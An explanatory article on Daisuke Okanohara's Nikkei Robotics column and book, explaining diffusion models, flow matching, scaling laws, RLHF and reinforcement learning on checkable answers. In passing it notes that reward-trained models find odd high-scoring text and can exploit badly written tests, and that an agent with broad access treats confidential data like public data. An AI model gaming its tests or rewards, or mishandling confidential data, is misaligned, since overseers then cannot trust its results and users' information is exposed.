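# Daisuke Okanohara's Nikkei Robotics column "AI最前線" and the book 「AI技術の最前線」

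## The author, the column and the book

"AI最前線" (roughly "The AI Front Line") is a column on deep learning research in *Nikkei Robotics*, a monthly Japanese trade magazine. Daisuke Okanohara, who writes it, is a computer scientist who co-founded the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks (PFN) in 2014 and became its chief executive in November 2025. Each column explains current research to engineers in a few pages. In August 2022, Nikkei BP, which publishes the magazine, also published a book by Okanohara titled 「AI技術の最前線 これからのAIを読み解く先端技術73」 ("The Front Line of AI Technology: 73 Advanced Technologies for Making Sense of the AI to Come").

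Much of the column is behind a paywall. Non-subscribers can see only an opening paragraph of many installments, or a title and page numbers in a library catalogue.

Deep learning, the column's main subject, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Training fits these parameters to data. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Applying the trained network to new data is called inference.

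Training usually needs more computing power than any other step, because it goes over a large body of data repeatedly. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. The network that chooses AlphaGo's moves has 4 million parameters, and IPA assumes that training it on 30 million board positions takes three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

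### Okanohara and Preferred Networks

Okanohara, born in 1982, founded his first company, Preferred Infrastructure, with Toru Nishikawa and others in 2006, while he was a graduate student at the University of Tokyo. The student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun interviewed him about those years for its profile *Daisuke Okanohara, Co-founder and President & CEO, Preferred Networks, Inc*. He had won a place three times in Mitou Youth, an IPA programme that pays young engineers to develop their own software, and his last project there led to the company's search engine business. He also worked on product development for a month or two as an intern at Google's headquarters, and brought Google's way of working back to his firm. He received his doctorate in information science and technology in 2010.

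Okanohara told Gakusei Shinbun that his case for AI started from hardware. Many people still thought AI impractical, but computers had been getting about 1.5 times faster every year for decades, which compounds to a factor of roughly 3,300 over 20 years. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network for recognising images, far outperformed earlier methods. Okanohara and Nishikawa decided to work only on deep learning. They split off the search business and founded PFN in March 2014. According to Preferred Networks' *経営者略歴* (executive biographies), they did so to speed up the practical use of deep learning.

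PFN aimed at physical industry from the beginning: manufacturing, logistics, robotics and materials. Okanohara says few competitors did the same because putting AI to work in the real world takes so much time and money. Toyota and the industrial robot maker FANUC became development partners. PFN announced its partnership with FANUC in June 2015, a month before *Nikkei Robotics* first appeared, so Okanohara, as PFN's co-founder, was a natural choice of columnist for the new magazine. The company has since expanded into most areas of AI. It designs AI processors, builds supercomputers and rents out their computing power, and develops PLaMo, a large language model (a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text). Its products include Kachaka, a small robot that carries things around indoors, and Matlantis, which simulates materials at the atomic level. Okanohara also heads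 the subsidiary that sells Matlantis.

His title changed several times while the column was running. He was first executive vice president and then chief operating officer. Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Name Changes* announced that change and added that he and Nishikawa would go on making critical decisions "together as partners without distinction of rank". On 21 December 2021 he moved to a new post, which PFN calls Chief Executive Researcher in English and 最高研究責任者, literally "chief research officer", in Japanese. According to Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2021), the company created the post to strengthen research and development and to incubate new businesses. Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Change* (2025) records that he kept it when he also became chief technology officer, responsible for technology strategy, on 28 February 2025. On 26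 November 2025 he succeeded Nishikawa as chief executive, and Nishikawa became chairman. Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025) attributes this change to the need to speed up development and improve governance.

The book and the 2022 and 2023 installments therefore come from his time as head of research. While he was explaining techniques to the magazine's readers, he was also deciding which ones his company should pursue.

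### The column

Library catalogues give dates for four installments of the column, each with the same number as its issue of Nikkei Robotics. CiNii Research, a Japanese index of academic literature, lists Nikkei Robotics' *AI最前線(第84回)Foundation Model* (2022) on pages 12 to 14 of the July 2022 issue. Okanohara's *第92回 フローマッチング* (2023), on pages 36 to 38 of the March 2023 issue, covers flow matching, a way to train models that generate images and other data. The catalogue of the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, lists the next two. Okanohara's *AI最前線(第93回)カチャカ スマートファニチャー空間を実現するエンジン* (2023), about PFN's own robot Kachaka, is on pages 10 to 12 of the April 2023 issue, and his *AI最前線(第94回)ChatGPT/GPT-4* (2023) is on pages 16 to 19 of the May 2023 issue.

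Each of the four has the same number as the issue that contains it. The monthly magazine reached issue 84 in July 2022, so its first issue must have been dated August 2015. The CiNii entry for Nikkei BP's *Nikkei Robotics* (2015) confirms that date and lists July 2015 as the start of publication.

The column very probably began in that first issue, because its 84th installment appeared in issue 84. If Okanohara had started late or missed a month, the installment numbers would have fallen behind the issue numbers. This inference could be wrong if *Nikkei Robotics* sometimes printed two installments in one issue, or if its editors gave each installment the number of its issue. A contents page from August 2015 would show whether the column began then.

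If the inference holds, Okanohara wrote an installment every month for at least seven years and nine months, up to May 2023. Three of the four installments are three pages long, and the one on ChatGPT is four. Their place in the magazine varied, with one starting on page 10 and another on page 36. The CiNii record of installment 92 also includes a short biography of Okanohara, which lists his post at PFN, the founding of Preferred Infrastructure, his doctorate, his recognition as a "super creator" in IPA's Mitou programme and a President's Award from the University of Tokyo.

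The column was still running in July 2025, when PFN's executive biographies described it as 連載中, "currently being serialised". At one installment a month, it would by then have reached about number 120. Its status since Okanohara became chief executive is less clear. The biography accompanying Nishikawa and Okanohara's *Co-Founders' Message*, which dates from after the change, mentions "several books" but not the column. This is weak evidence that the column has ended, because the same short text doesn't name any of the books either. The National Diet Library lists the magazine, a Nikkei BP monthly, as a continuing publication. Recent installments have become harder to trace because CiNii announced in June 2025 that it was suspending and deleting the data Nikkei BP had supplied. Readers in Japan can still consult print copies, and CiNii counts 34 libraries there that hold the magazine.

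### The book

According to the National Diet Library's record, Okanohara's *AI技術の最前線* (2022) is a 222-page paperback, 26 centimetres tall, with the ISBN 978-4-296-11291-3. The publisher's blurb in the same record describes the book as an account of the world's AI technology written 手加減なし ("without going easy") and a serious guide to the essence of AI technology, with deep learning at the centre.

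One month after *AI技術の最前線*, Nikkei BP published *AIってそういうことか!* (2022) ("So That's What AI Is!"), which the two founders, Nishikawa and Okanohara, wrote with others. Its blurb is addressed to 文系 businesspeople, those educated in the humanities or social sciences, and its subtitle offers PFN's methods for use at work. Librarians classed it under business management, and *AI技術の最前線* under information science. Because the later book served non-technical readers, Nikkei BP could leave the harder one to engineers and others willing to follow technical argument.

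It is safe to infer that the book grew out of the column, because they have the same author and publisher and almost the same title. How Okanohara and Nikkei BP turned the column into the book is less clear. The column had reached installment 84 or 85 by August 2022, but the book's subtitle lists 73 technologies. They may have dropped some installments, merged several into one item, or stopped at installment 73, which by the same monthly count appeared in August 2021. The catalogue record is consistent with all of these, and with some items being newly written.

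The record shows that the book opens with a part on what intelligence and deep learning are, whose first chapter covers attempts to explain why deep learning works. Items are numbered by chapter (1-1, 1-2), so at least this part is arranged by theme and not by publication date. The book has 73 items in 222 pages, or about three pages each, which is close to the length of the 2022 and 2023 installments. The opening item, on why deep learning learns so well, is shorter, starting on page 12 with the next item on page 14. These lengths suggest that Okanohara reprinted the pieces at roughly their original length rather than expanding them into full chapters. They don't show how much he revised the wording, which matters because an explanation of AI from 2015 could be badly out of date by 2022.

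Okanohara's other books include 『拡散モデル』 on diffusion models (generative models that learn to remove noise step by step), 『大規模言語モデルは新たな知能か』 on whether large language models are a new kind of intelligence, and 『ディープラーニングを支える技術』, an introduction to the techniques behind deep learning. In Tanaka's *初学者のためのディープラーニング講座* (2023), a reading guide from Kindai University's engineering faculty, Tanaka praises this last book's many diagrams and plain treatment of broad and deep material, and calls it and its sequel required reading for beginners in AI.

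## How the column explains generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and produces new samples from it. For example, a model trained on photographs produces new pictures. *Nikkei Robotics* has covered diffusion models and flow matching, two closely related ways of building a generative model.

The article on diffusion is titled 「拡散モデル：これまでにない生成品質と多様性を達成する生成モデル」 ("Diffusion Models: Generative Models That Achieve Unprecedented Quality and Diversity"). The title includes no installment number, author or date. The article probably belongs to Okanohara's column, because its title is a method's name followed by a short description, as is the full heading of his installment 92, 「フローマッチング:非拡散モデルによる生成」 ("Flow Matching: Generation by a Non-Diffusion Model"). This evidence is thin. CiNii has none of the text of installment 92.

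Statements here about the content of the two articles are therefore based on their titles. Okanohara's free lecture slides show how he explains the same methods to other audiences. On 17 March 2023, the same month as installment 92, he gave a workshop talk on both methods, with slides under the Preferred Networks name. His keynote to the Japanese Neural Network Society later that year, *Learning and Inference Based on Diffusion and Flow* (Okanohara, 2023), covered much of the same material. He also wrote there that "AI最前線" had run every month since 2015, which supports the view that the column began in the magazine's first issue.

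### Diffusion models

Diffusion models date from 2015, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) was the first paper to produce high-quality images with them. Its method adds noise to data and trains a network to identify the noise.

Let y be a piece of data, for instance the brightness of one pixel, and let ε be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Diffusion mixes the two:

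x = √a·y + √(1−a)·ε

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the data remains. With a = 0.64, the weights on the data y and the noise ε are 0.8 and 0.6. If y = 2 and ε = −0.5, then x = 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. The network receives 1.3 and the noise level, and must output −0.5. A correct output also lets us recover the data, since (1.3 + 0.3)/0.8 = 2.

The task is impossible with a single number, because many pairs of y and ε produce 1.3. In an image, the formula applies to every pixel. The network takes in all the noisy pixels together, so it can use the edges, textures and shapes still visible under the noise to narrow down what the original could have been.

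Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels, with the variance of the noise added at each step rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, a falls to about 0.00004, so almost nothing of the image is left. Training can use the formula above to go directly to any level without running the earlier steps, because a sum of normally distributed noises is also normally distributed.

In each round of training, the program picks an image, a noise level and some noise at random, and mixes the noise into the image at that level. It then runs the network once to predict the noise, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared difference between the predicted and real noise. This is regression, the ordinary statistical problem of predicting a number from an input. The program generated the noise, so it already has the right answer and nobody has to label the images.

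Ho and colleagues derived this squared error from a bound on how probable the model makes the data, by dropping the weight that the bound gives each noise level. They compared the versions on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images. Their measure was FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. With the weights, the network did about as well predicting the noise (13.51) as predicting the average of the next, slightly cleaner image (13.22). Without them, predicting the noise reached 3.17, while predicting the average became unstable. They argue that the original weights emphasise nearly clean images, and that removing them lets the network focus on the harder, noisier ones. Dropping the weights improved how the generated images look, but slightly lowered the probability the model assigns to real images.

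To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works back through the levels. At each one it applies

new x = (x − β/√(1−a)·ε̂)/√(1−β) + σ·z

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, β is the variance that this step added on the way out, and z is a little fresh noise of size σ. The program leaves out the fresh noise at the last step.

The model can't produce the finished picture in one step because, when x is almost pure noise, nearly any image could lie behind it, and the guess with the smallest squared error is a blurred average of them all. A small step towards that average rules out some possibilities, so the next estimate is sharper, and the process repeats. This takes 1,000 runs of the network for every image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) keeps the training procedure and changes only how the program draws samples, which makes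 generation 10 to 50 times faster. The sampler can also leave out the fresh noise, so that each starting noise leads to exactly one image.

### Flow matching

Installment 92 covers flow matching and appeared five months after the paper that introduced it, *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). In that paper, Lipman, Chen and colleagues argued that diffusion allows only a narrow choice of paths between noise and data, which makes training long and requires special sampling methods. They turned to an older kind of model, the continuous normalizing flow, in which a network outputs a velocity for every position and time, and a sample follows these velocities from noise to data. Earlier researchers had trained such models by simulating the whole path, which took a lot of computation.

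Lipman and colleagues avoid the simulation by fixing the route in advance. In the simplest case it is a straight line:

x = (1−t)·ε + t·y

Time t runs from 0, where x is pure noise, to 1, where x is data. (The paper stops the line slightly short of y, which makes no difference here.) The velocity along the line is constant at y − ε. If ε = −1, y = 3 and t = 0.25, then x = −0.75 + 0.75 = 0 and the velocity is 4. In the remaining 0.75 units of time, the point travels a distance of 3 and reaches y. Training is again regression. The program draws ε, y and t, computes x, and adjusts the network so that its output at x and t comes closer to y − ε.

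Lines can cross. The pair ε = 1 and y = −3 also passes through 0 at t = 0.25, but with velocity −4. The network receives only x = 0 and t = 0.25, so it has to output one velocity for both pairs. If the pairs are equally likely, the average squared error of an output v is ½(v − 4)² + ½(v + 4)² = v² + 16, which is smallest at v = 0, the mean of the two velocities. If the first pair were three times as likely as the second, the best output would be 2.

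A velocity of 0 is correct here, even though neither pair stands still at that point, because the model only has to get the distribution right at each moment, not reproduce individual paths. Equal amounts of probability cross the point in each direction, so the distribution develops exactly as it would if nothing crossed there. Lipman and colleagues prove in general that the averaged velocities carry the noise distribution to the data distribution. They also prove that regression on single pairs pushes the parameters, on average, in the same direction as regression on the averaged velocities would. This second result makes the method practical, because no one can compute the averages for real data.

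To draw a sample, the program picks a random ε and moves it in small steps, each time adding the predicted velocity multiplied by the step length. If the data consisted of the single value 3, a sample starting at −1 would move at velocity 4, and four steps of 0.25 would take it through 0, 1 and 2 to 3. A single step of length 1 would also reach 3. With realistic data, the averaged velocity changes along the way, so the path bends and the program needs more steps.

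On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lipman and colleagues report better likelihood and images than competing diffusion-based methods. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, singles out their comparison of two models with the same architecture, one trained by flow matching on straight lines and the other with the objective of Ho and colleagues. The flow matching model had better likelihood and FID, and needed fewer network runs per sample. Because the architecture was the same, the advantage must come from the training method. The straight lines are not the only reason, since Lipman and colleagues also found training more stable when they applied flow matching to the old diffusion routes. Other groups quickly adopted the method. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists leading results in images, video, speech, proteins and robotics.

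### The label "non-diffusion model"

The heading of installment 92 distinguishes flow matching from diffusion. Lipman and colleagues similarly call their straight lines "non-diffusion" paths, and the contrast is still common in teaching. In the online textbook chapter *Flow Matching*, Fuge (2025) introduces the method by asking whether a model could do the same job as diffusion using a deterministic flow instead of noise.

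The label fairly describes how samples are drawn, but it is less distinctive than it sounds. A flow matching model uses randomness only for its starting point, whereas the sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh noise at nearly every step. But in 2020, two years before flow matching, Song and colleagues had already drawn samples from diffusion models without adding fresh noise.

That claim doesn't hold for what the network learns, because a network trained for flow matching can do the job of one trained for diffusion, and vice versa. Suppose a network predicts the velocity v at a point x and time t on the straight line. Then x − t·v predicts the noise, and x + (1−t)·v predicts the data. In the example with x = 0, t = 0.25 and v = 4, these formulas give the original pair, −1 and 3. The two methods' mixtures of noise and data also differ only in scale. At t = 0.25, flow matching weights the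 noise by 0.75 and the data by 0.25. Dividing both weights by 0.79 makes their squares add up to 1 and gives the diffusion mixture with a = 0.1.

Later work states the same point in general terms. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models*, by Zhou, Gu and colleagues, reports that researchers have shown diffusion and flow matching to be theoretically equivalent when the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed). In *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) call them "the same recipe with different prediction targets" and treat flow matching as part of diffusion. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* instead places flows, diffusions and processes that move in sudden jumps inside one wider framework. In the original flow matching paper, Lipman and colleagues had already obtained the usual diffusion routes as special cases of their own.

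The remaining differences are practical. The choice of route and prediction target changes how heavily training weights each noise level and how many steps a sampler needs. The equivalence requires Gaussian noise, so "non-diffusion" is a better name for flows that start from another distribution.

Okanohara knew that flow matching and diffusion models were closely related when the installment came out. In his workshop slides from the same month, he wrote that flow matching fits the same framework as diffusion models but is better in many practical respects. In the keynote later that year, he described both methods as a "flow" that gradually turns noise into data. The heading of installment 92 is therefore best read as an announcement of something new to engineers who had just learned about diffusion. CiNii doesn't record who chose the wording, so it may also be an editor's.

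### The style of explanation

Okanohara starts the workshop talk with the idea that a diffusion model learns how to generate data by destroying it. He then presents results, listing fields where diffusion had overtaken earlier methods and noting that more than 100 million pictures had been generated from text. He turns to the formulas after that. The problem that diffusion solved comes late, in four slides on why the method works so well. The title of the magazine's diffusion article also puts the result first, in the words "unprecedented quality and diversity".

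Those four slides give a likely reason for the word "diversity". Before diffusion, many image generators were generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Okanohara notes that this training often fails, and that the first network tends to produce only a few kinds of image. A diffusion model solves a single regression problem, so it trains stably for a long time on large amounts of data.

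Another of his reasons is meant for people who have to run these systems. A generation process of 1,000 steps is in effect a network of 1,000 layers, each of which is itself a huge network. Training them all at once would take more memory than any computer has, but diffusion models can be trained one step at a time, and a single step fits in memory. He also points out that noise wipes out fine detail first and overall structure last, so generation, which runs in the opposite direction, settles a picture's composition before its details. Readers of a trade magazine could easily follow both arguments without the mathematics.

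The slides contain a good deal of mathematics, usually with a plain explanation beside it. Okanohara writes a single denoising step in three equivalent ways, which he describes as adding the estimated correction, following the score, and subtracting the estimated noise. The score is the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest. He uses a drawing to explain why a network that removes noise learns this direction. Noise moves a point away from the region where data are common, and the point could have started at many places in that region. The sideways parts of the possible paths back cancel out, leaving only the direction straight towards the region.

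His other comparisons come from physics. He describes training as a search for the route from noise to data that wastes the least free energy, which helps only readers who have studied thermodynamics. He also uses Langevin dynamics and the Fokker–Planck equation, both from the physics of random motion, without defining them. The slides were for a research workshop, whose audience could follow this, so they are probably harder than the column. In the keynote he described his 2022 Nikkei BP book as covering "individual deep topics" and listed it separately from his books for general readers and on the basics. A reader of the column would therefore already need to know what a neural network is and how training works.

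Some of these explanations have hardly changed over the years. In *AI for Physics and Physics for AI*, a talk to physicists, Okanohara (2026) defines diffusion models in the same two sentences as in the 2023 workshop slides. Since he reused this wording between talks, he may well have used it in the magazine articles too.

His workshop talk covers flow matching in one slide, and the explanation suffers from being so short. He writes that averaging the best route for each data point yields the optimal transport between the data and the noise, meaning the way of moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement. Lipman and colleagues warn against this conclusion, because each route is optimal for its own data point but the averaged flow need not be optimal for the whole. The slide also cites a paper by Tong and colleagues, which uses optimal transport to pair noise with data,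 and his sentence may be a compression of both papers. An engineer who took it literally would expect straighter paths and fewer sampling steps than the basic method delivers. The keynote slides repeat the sentence but add a three-step training recipe and a reason to prefer flow matching, which is that it is easier to apply to data on curved surfaces because its equation has no random term.

Okanohara is open about the limits of diffusion models and about his own views. He says that they don't discover how their data really came about. StyleGAN, an earlier image generator, learned to change the viewpoint of a scene, and he doesn't expect the same from diffusion. He calls the choice of noise levels, which newcomers might leave at the default, "actually very important". At the end of the workshop talk he proposes that the brain may compute by removing noise, since each neuron's firing is a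 noisy version of a value that its neighbours could help to predict. He labels this a hypothesis and says it's still unclear whether a network can learn even one denoising step without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter should change. Brains probably can't carry out backpropagation.

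## What the column said about foundation models and ChatGPT

Of the installments with a known date, two are about large language models. Installment 84, published in July 2022, is titled 「Foundation Model : 巨大モデルが今後のAIシステムの基礎となるか」 ("Foundation Model: Will Huge Models Become the Basis of Future AI Systems?"). Installment 94, from May 2023, is titled 「ChatGPT/GPT-4 : なぜ人のように対話でき多くのタスクをこなせるのか」 ("ChatGPT/GPT-4: Why Can They Converse Like People and Handle Many Tasks?").

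Library catalogues list these titles but don't include the text, so they don't show how he answered either question, which papers he used, or whether he named any limits or dangers. Research from those years clarifies what the questions meant and what evidence was available to answer them.

### Foundation models in July 2022

The term "foundation model" was less than a year old. Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They defined it as a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training generally uses self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data itself. For example, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the actual next word is the right answer. As a result, according to IEEE's *Foundation models*, developers now train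 one general model and specialise it, instead of training a separate model for each task.

Bommasani and colleagues organised their report around two themes. One is emergence, in which a model gains abilities that nobody built in. Their main example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. If a user types a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, GPT-3 continues with the French for it. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and its parameters don't change while it translates. Emergence is also a worry, because developers can't list in advance what such a model will be able to do.

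The other theme is homogenisation, meaning that many applications come to depend on a few models. In 2021 nearly all the best language-processing systems were already adaptations of a handful of models such as Google's BERT. Every application built on one of these models inherits its flaws as well as its improvements.

The case for making the models huge came mainly from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues. They measured how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability p to the token that really came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a lower loss means better prediction. As Manning's *From foundations to frontier* explains, the average loss depends mainly on three resources: parameters, training data and computing power. When data and computing power are plentiful,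 Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with N parameters has a loss of about

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.99 for one with 10 billion. The probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 9% to about 14%. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 16%. Kaplan and colleagues had tested models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so the 1.99 is an extrapolation.

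A company could use such a curve to estimate the benefit of a large model before paying for it. But the exponent is small, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. By July 2022 there was also a strong argument that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of computation they used. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same amount of computation, it outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

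Loss is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2022, a month before the installment, lists tasks on which small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, if a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the chance of a correct answer from 11% to 60%. Accuracy on each token improves gradually, but a user who needs the whole answer still sees a jump.

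For readers of a robotics magazine, the open question was whether any of this would carry over from text to robots. The best evidence at the time was Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on text, images, video games and robot-arm control. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Zolna, Parisotto and colleagues reported that it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. That showed one network could handle very different tasks, but half an expert's score is far too low for factory work.

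### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it passed 100 million users within two months. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. Suzuki (2023) notes in *ChatGPTを支える技術* ("The Technology Behind ChatGPT") that OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons, and he expected large companies to withhold such details from then on. Anyone explaining GPT-4 in May 2023 therefore had to reason from earlier models. The best documented was InstructGPT. Slides published in March 2023 by Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2023) describe ChatGPT as the product of the same procedure, applied to conversation.

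The procedure begins with next-token prediction. Yoshimasa Tsuruoka (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, illustrates it in *言語生成AIの仕組み* ("How Language-Generating AI Works") with the unfinished Japanese sentence "If that ball goes into the goal". The model gives a probability of 0.153 to a word for "win", 0.114 to "comeback", 0.072 to "lose" and less to many others. In the training text the next word is "comeback", so the loss is −ln 0.114, or 2.17. Training adjusts the parameters to make "comeback" slightly more likely after these words, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. To write, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

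This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text. Given a question, the model may add more questions instead of answering, because lists of questions are common on the web. Two further stages turn it into something people can talk to.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, people write good answers to a range of requests, and the developers continue next-token training on those examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts, written by the contractors or submitted by customers. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues describe the work in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022).

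Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The model writes between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits the rankings. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

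P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the reward model's probability that the contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference matters. Training widens the gap if the contractor preferred A, and narrows or reverses it if the contractor preferred B. The adjustment is larger in the second case because the model had given B a probability of only 0.27.

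Finally, the developers train the language model using the reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this process would find odd texts that happen to score highly, so the developers subtract a penalty from the score, β·ln(p_new/p_old), where p_old is the probability of the answer before this stage and p_new is its probability now. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2 but has become 100 times as likely ends up with 2 − 0.46 = 1.54.

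Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed none of the training prompts. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size. The figure was still 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3. Contractors who had produced no training data had much the same preferences, so the model hadn't simply adapted to the preferences of those who trained it.

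The comparison gives a fairly good answer to the question in the title of installment 94. The ability to handle many tasks comes mostly from pretraining, and the later stages let people use it simply by asking. The amounts of computation support this. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a full day of computing at a million billion operations per second), while the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took 60.

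The paper also reported problems the method didn't fix. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but more when the prompt asked for toxic ones, and its social biases hardly changed. The contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so the "human preference" in the method's name is an average over people who often disagreed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right quite closely before the later stages of training, but much less closely afterwards.

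### The two questions in 2026

Foundation models have become the basis of most AI systems, as the title of installment 84 suggested they might. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (2026), in its survey *AIモデル* ("AI Models"), counts them among the core technologies of AI research. The agency adds that research on recognition, language and the control of movement developed separately until about the 2010s. Roboticists took up the idea of foundation models soon after installment 94. At the Robotics Society of Japan's 2023 conference, Kawaharazuka and Matsushima (2023) spent half of their tutorial *基盤モデルの実ロボット応用* ("Applying Foundation Models to Real Robots") on using existing models and half on building new ones for robots.

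The word "huge" in the title has proved less accurate. In *生成AIの進化と未来* ("The Evolution and Future of Generative AI"), a talk at Japan's Ministry of Finance on 24 April 2026, Okanohara (2026) reported that an 8-billion-parameter PFN model scored 85.2 on a visual task, against 81.6 for a Chinese model with 235 billion parameters. PFN's figure is for its own model on one kind of task, but it fits the lesson of Chinchilla that size is only one factor in performance.

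In the talk, he also gives his own answer to a question close to that of installment 94. He traces language models back to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 generated strings of letters from letter frequencies, and argues that the models do more than parrot their data. His example is a detective novel that ends with the words "I see! The culprit is ...". He says a model that can predict the next word must have understood the whole book and worked out the solution. He calls next-word prediction a set of exercises for training intelligence.

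The example explains well why such a simple task can teach a model so much, but it is weaker as proof that the model understands. A model might name the culprit because it has read reviews of the book, or because the least suspicious character is often guilty. A fair test would use unpublished novels and change the clues to see whether the answer changes too. The argument is also about a model that predicts correctly, and it does not show how close training comes to producing one.

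Okanohara told the ministry that pretraining has levelled off at its current scale. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in December 2024 that there is only one internet and compared its data to fossil fuel. The limit is serious because halving the loss would take nearly 1,500 times as much text, given the data exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found, and developers already train on tens of trillions of characters by Okanohara's estimate. One way round the limit is better data. Citing Ruan (2024), he says a difference in data quality can have the same effect as multiplying computing power by several tens, and that developers now use AI models to filter training text and to write some of it.

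The larger change since installment 94 is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. A model attempts a mathematics problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one attempt in four is right, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while the other three are 0.25 below it and become less likely. For code, the program runs tests instead. This method needs no reward model, so the language model can't raise its reward just by sounding convincing, although it can still exploit badly written tests.

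*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, applied the method to a pretrained model without any instruction tuning. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning had been a small final adjustment. Okanohara says that performance grows in proportion to the amount of such training, which now rivals pretraining in scale and will probably overtake it.

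He adds that models trained this way also improve on other kinds of problem, and refers to *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues found that long training produced solutions the original model didn't reach even in many attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues had instead found that the original models, given hundreds of attempts per problem, solved as many problems as the trained ones, or more. On that evidence, training mainly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. The two results may differ because Liu and colleagues trained for much longer and on more varied tasks.

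Preference training has changed too. In the same month as installment 94, Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method that trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Developers still need human preferences, or an AI model's judgement, for requests such as a letter of condolence, where no program can check the answer.

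Okanohara also told the ministry that the length of the tasks language models can handle doubles every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. He said the price of a given level of ability falls each year to between a hundredth and a thousandth of what it was. At the faster rate, a job that costs 10,000 yen today would cost 10 yen next year.

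The dangers he named to the ministry come more from how language models are used than from how they work. Providers can analyse what users type into a cloud service. Governments can cut off access, and he pointed to the US Defense Department's designation of the American developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. These are practical examples of the problem Bommasani and colleagues saw in building many applications on a few models. He also warned that an AI agent treats confidential and public information alike if it has access to both, and called OpenClaw, a popular agent program, convenient but extremely dangerous.

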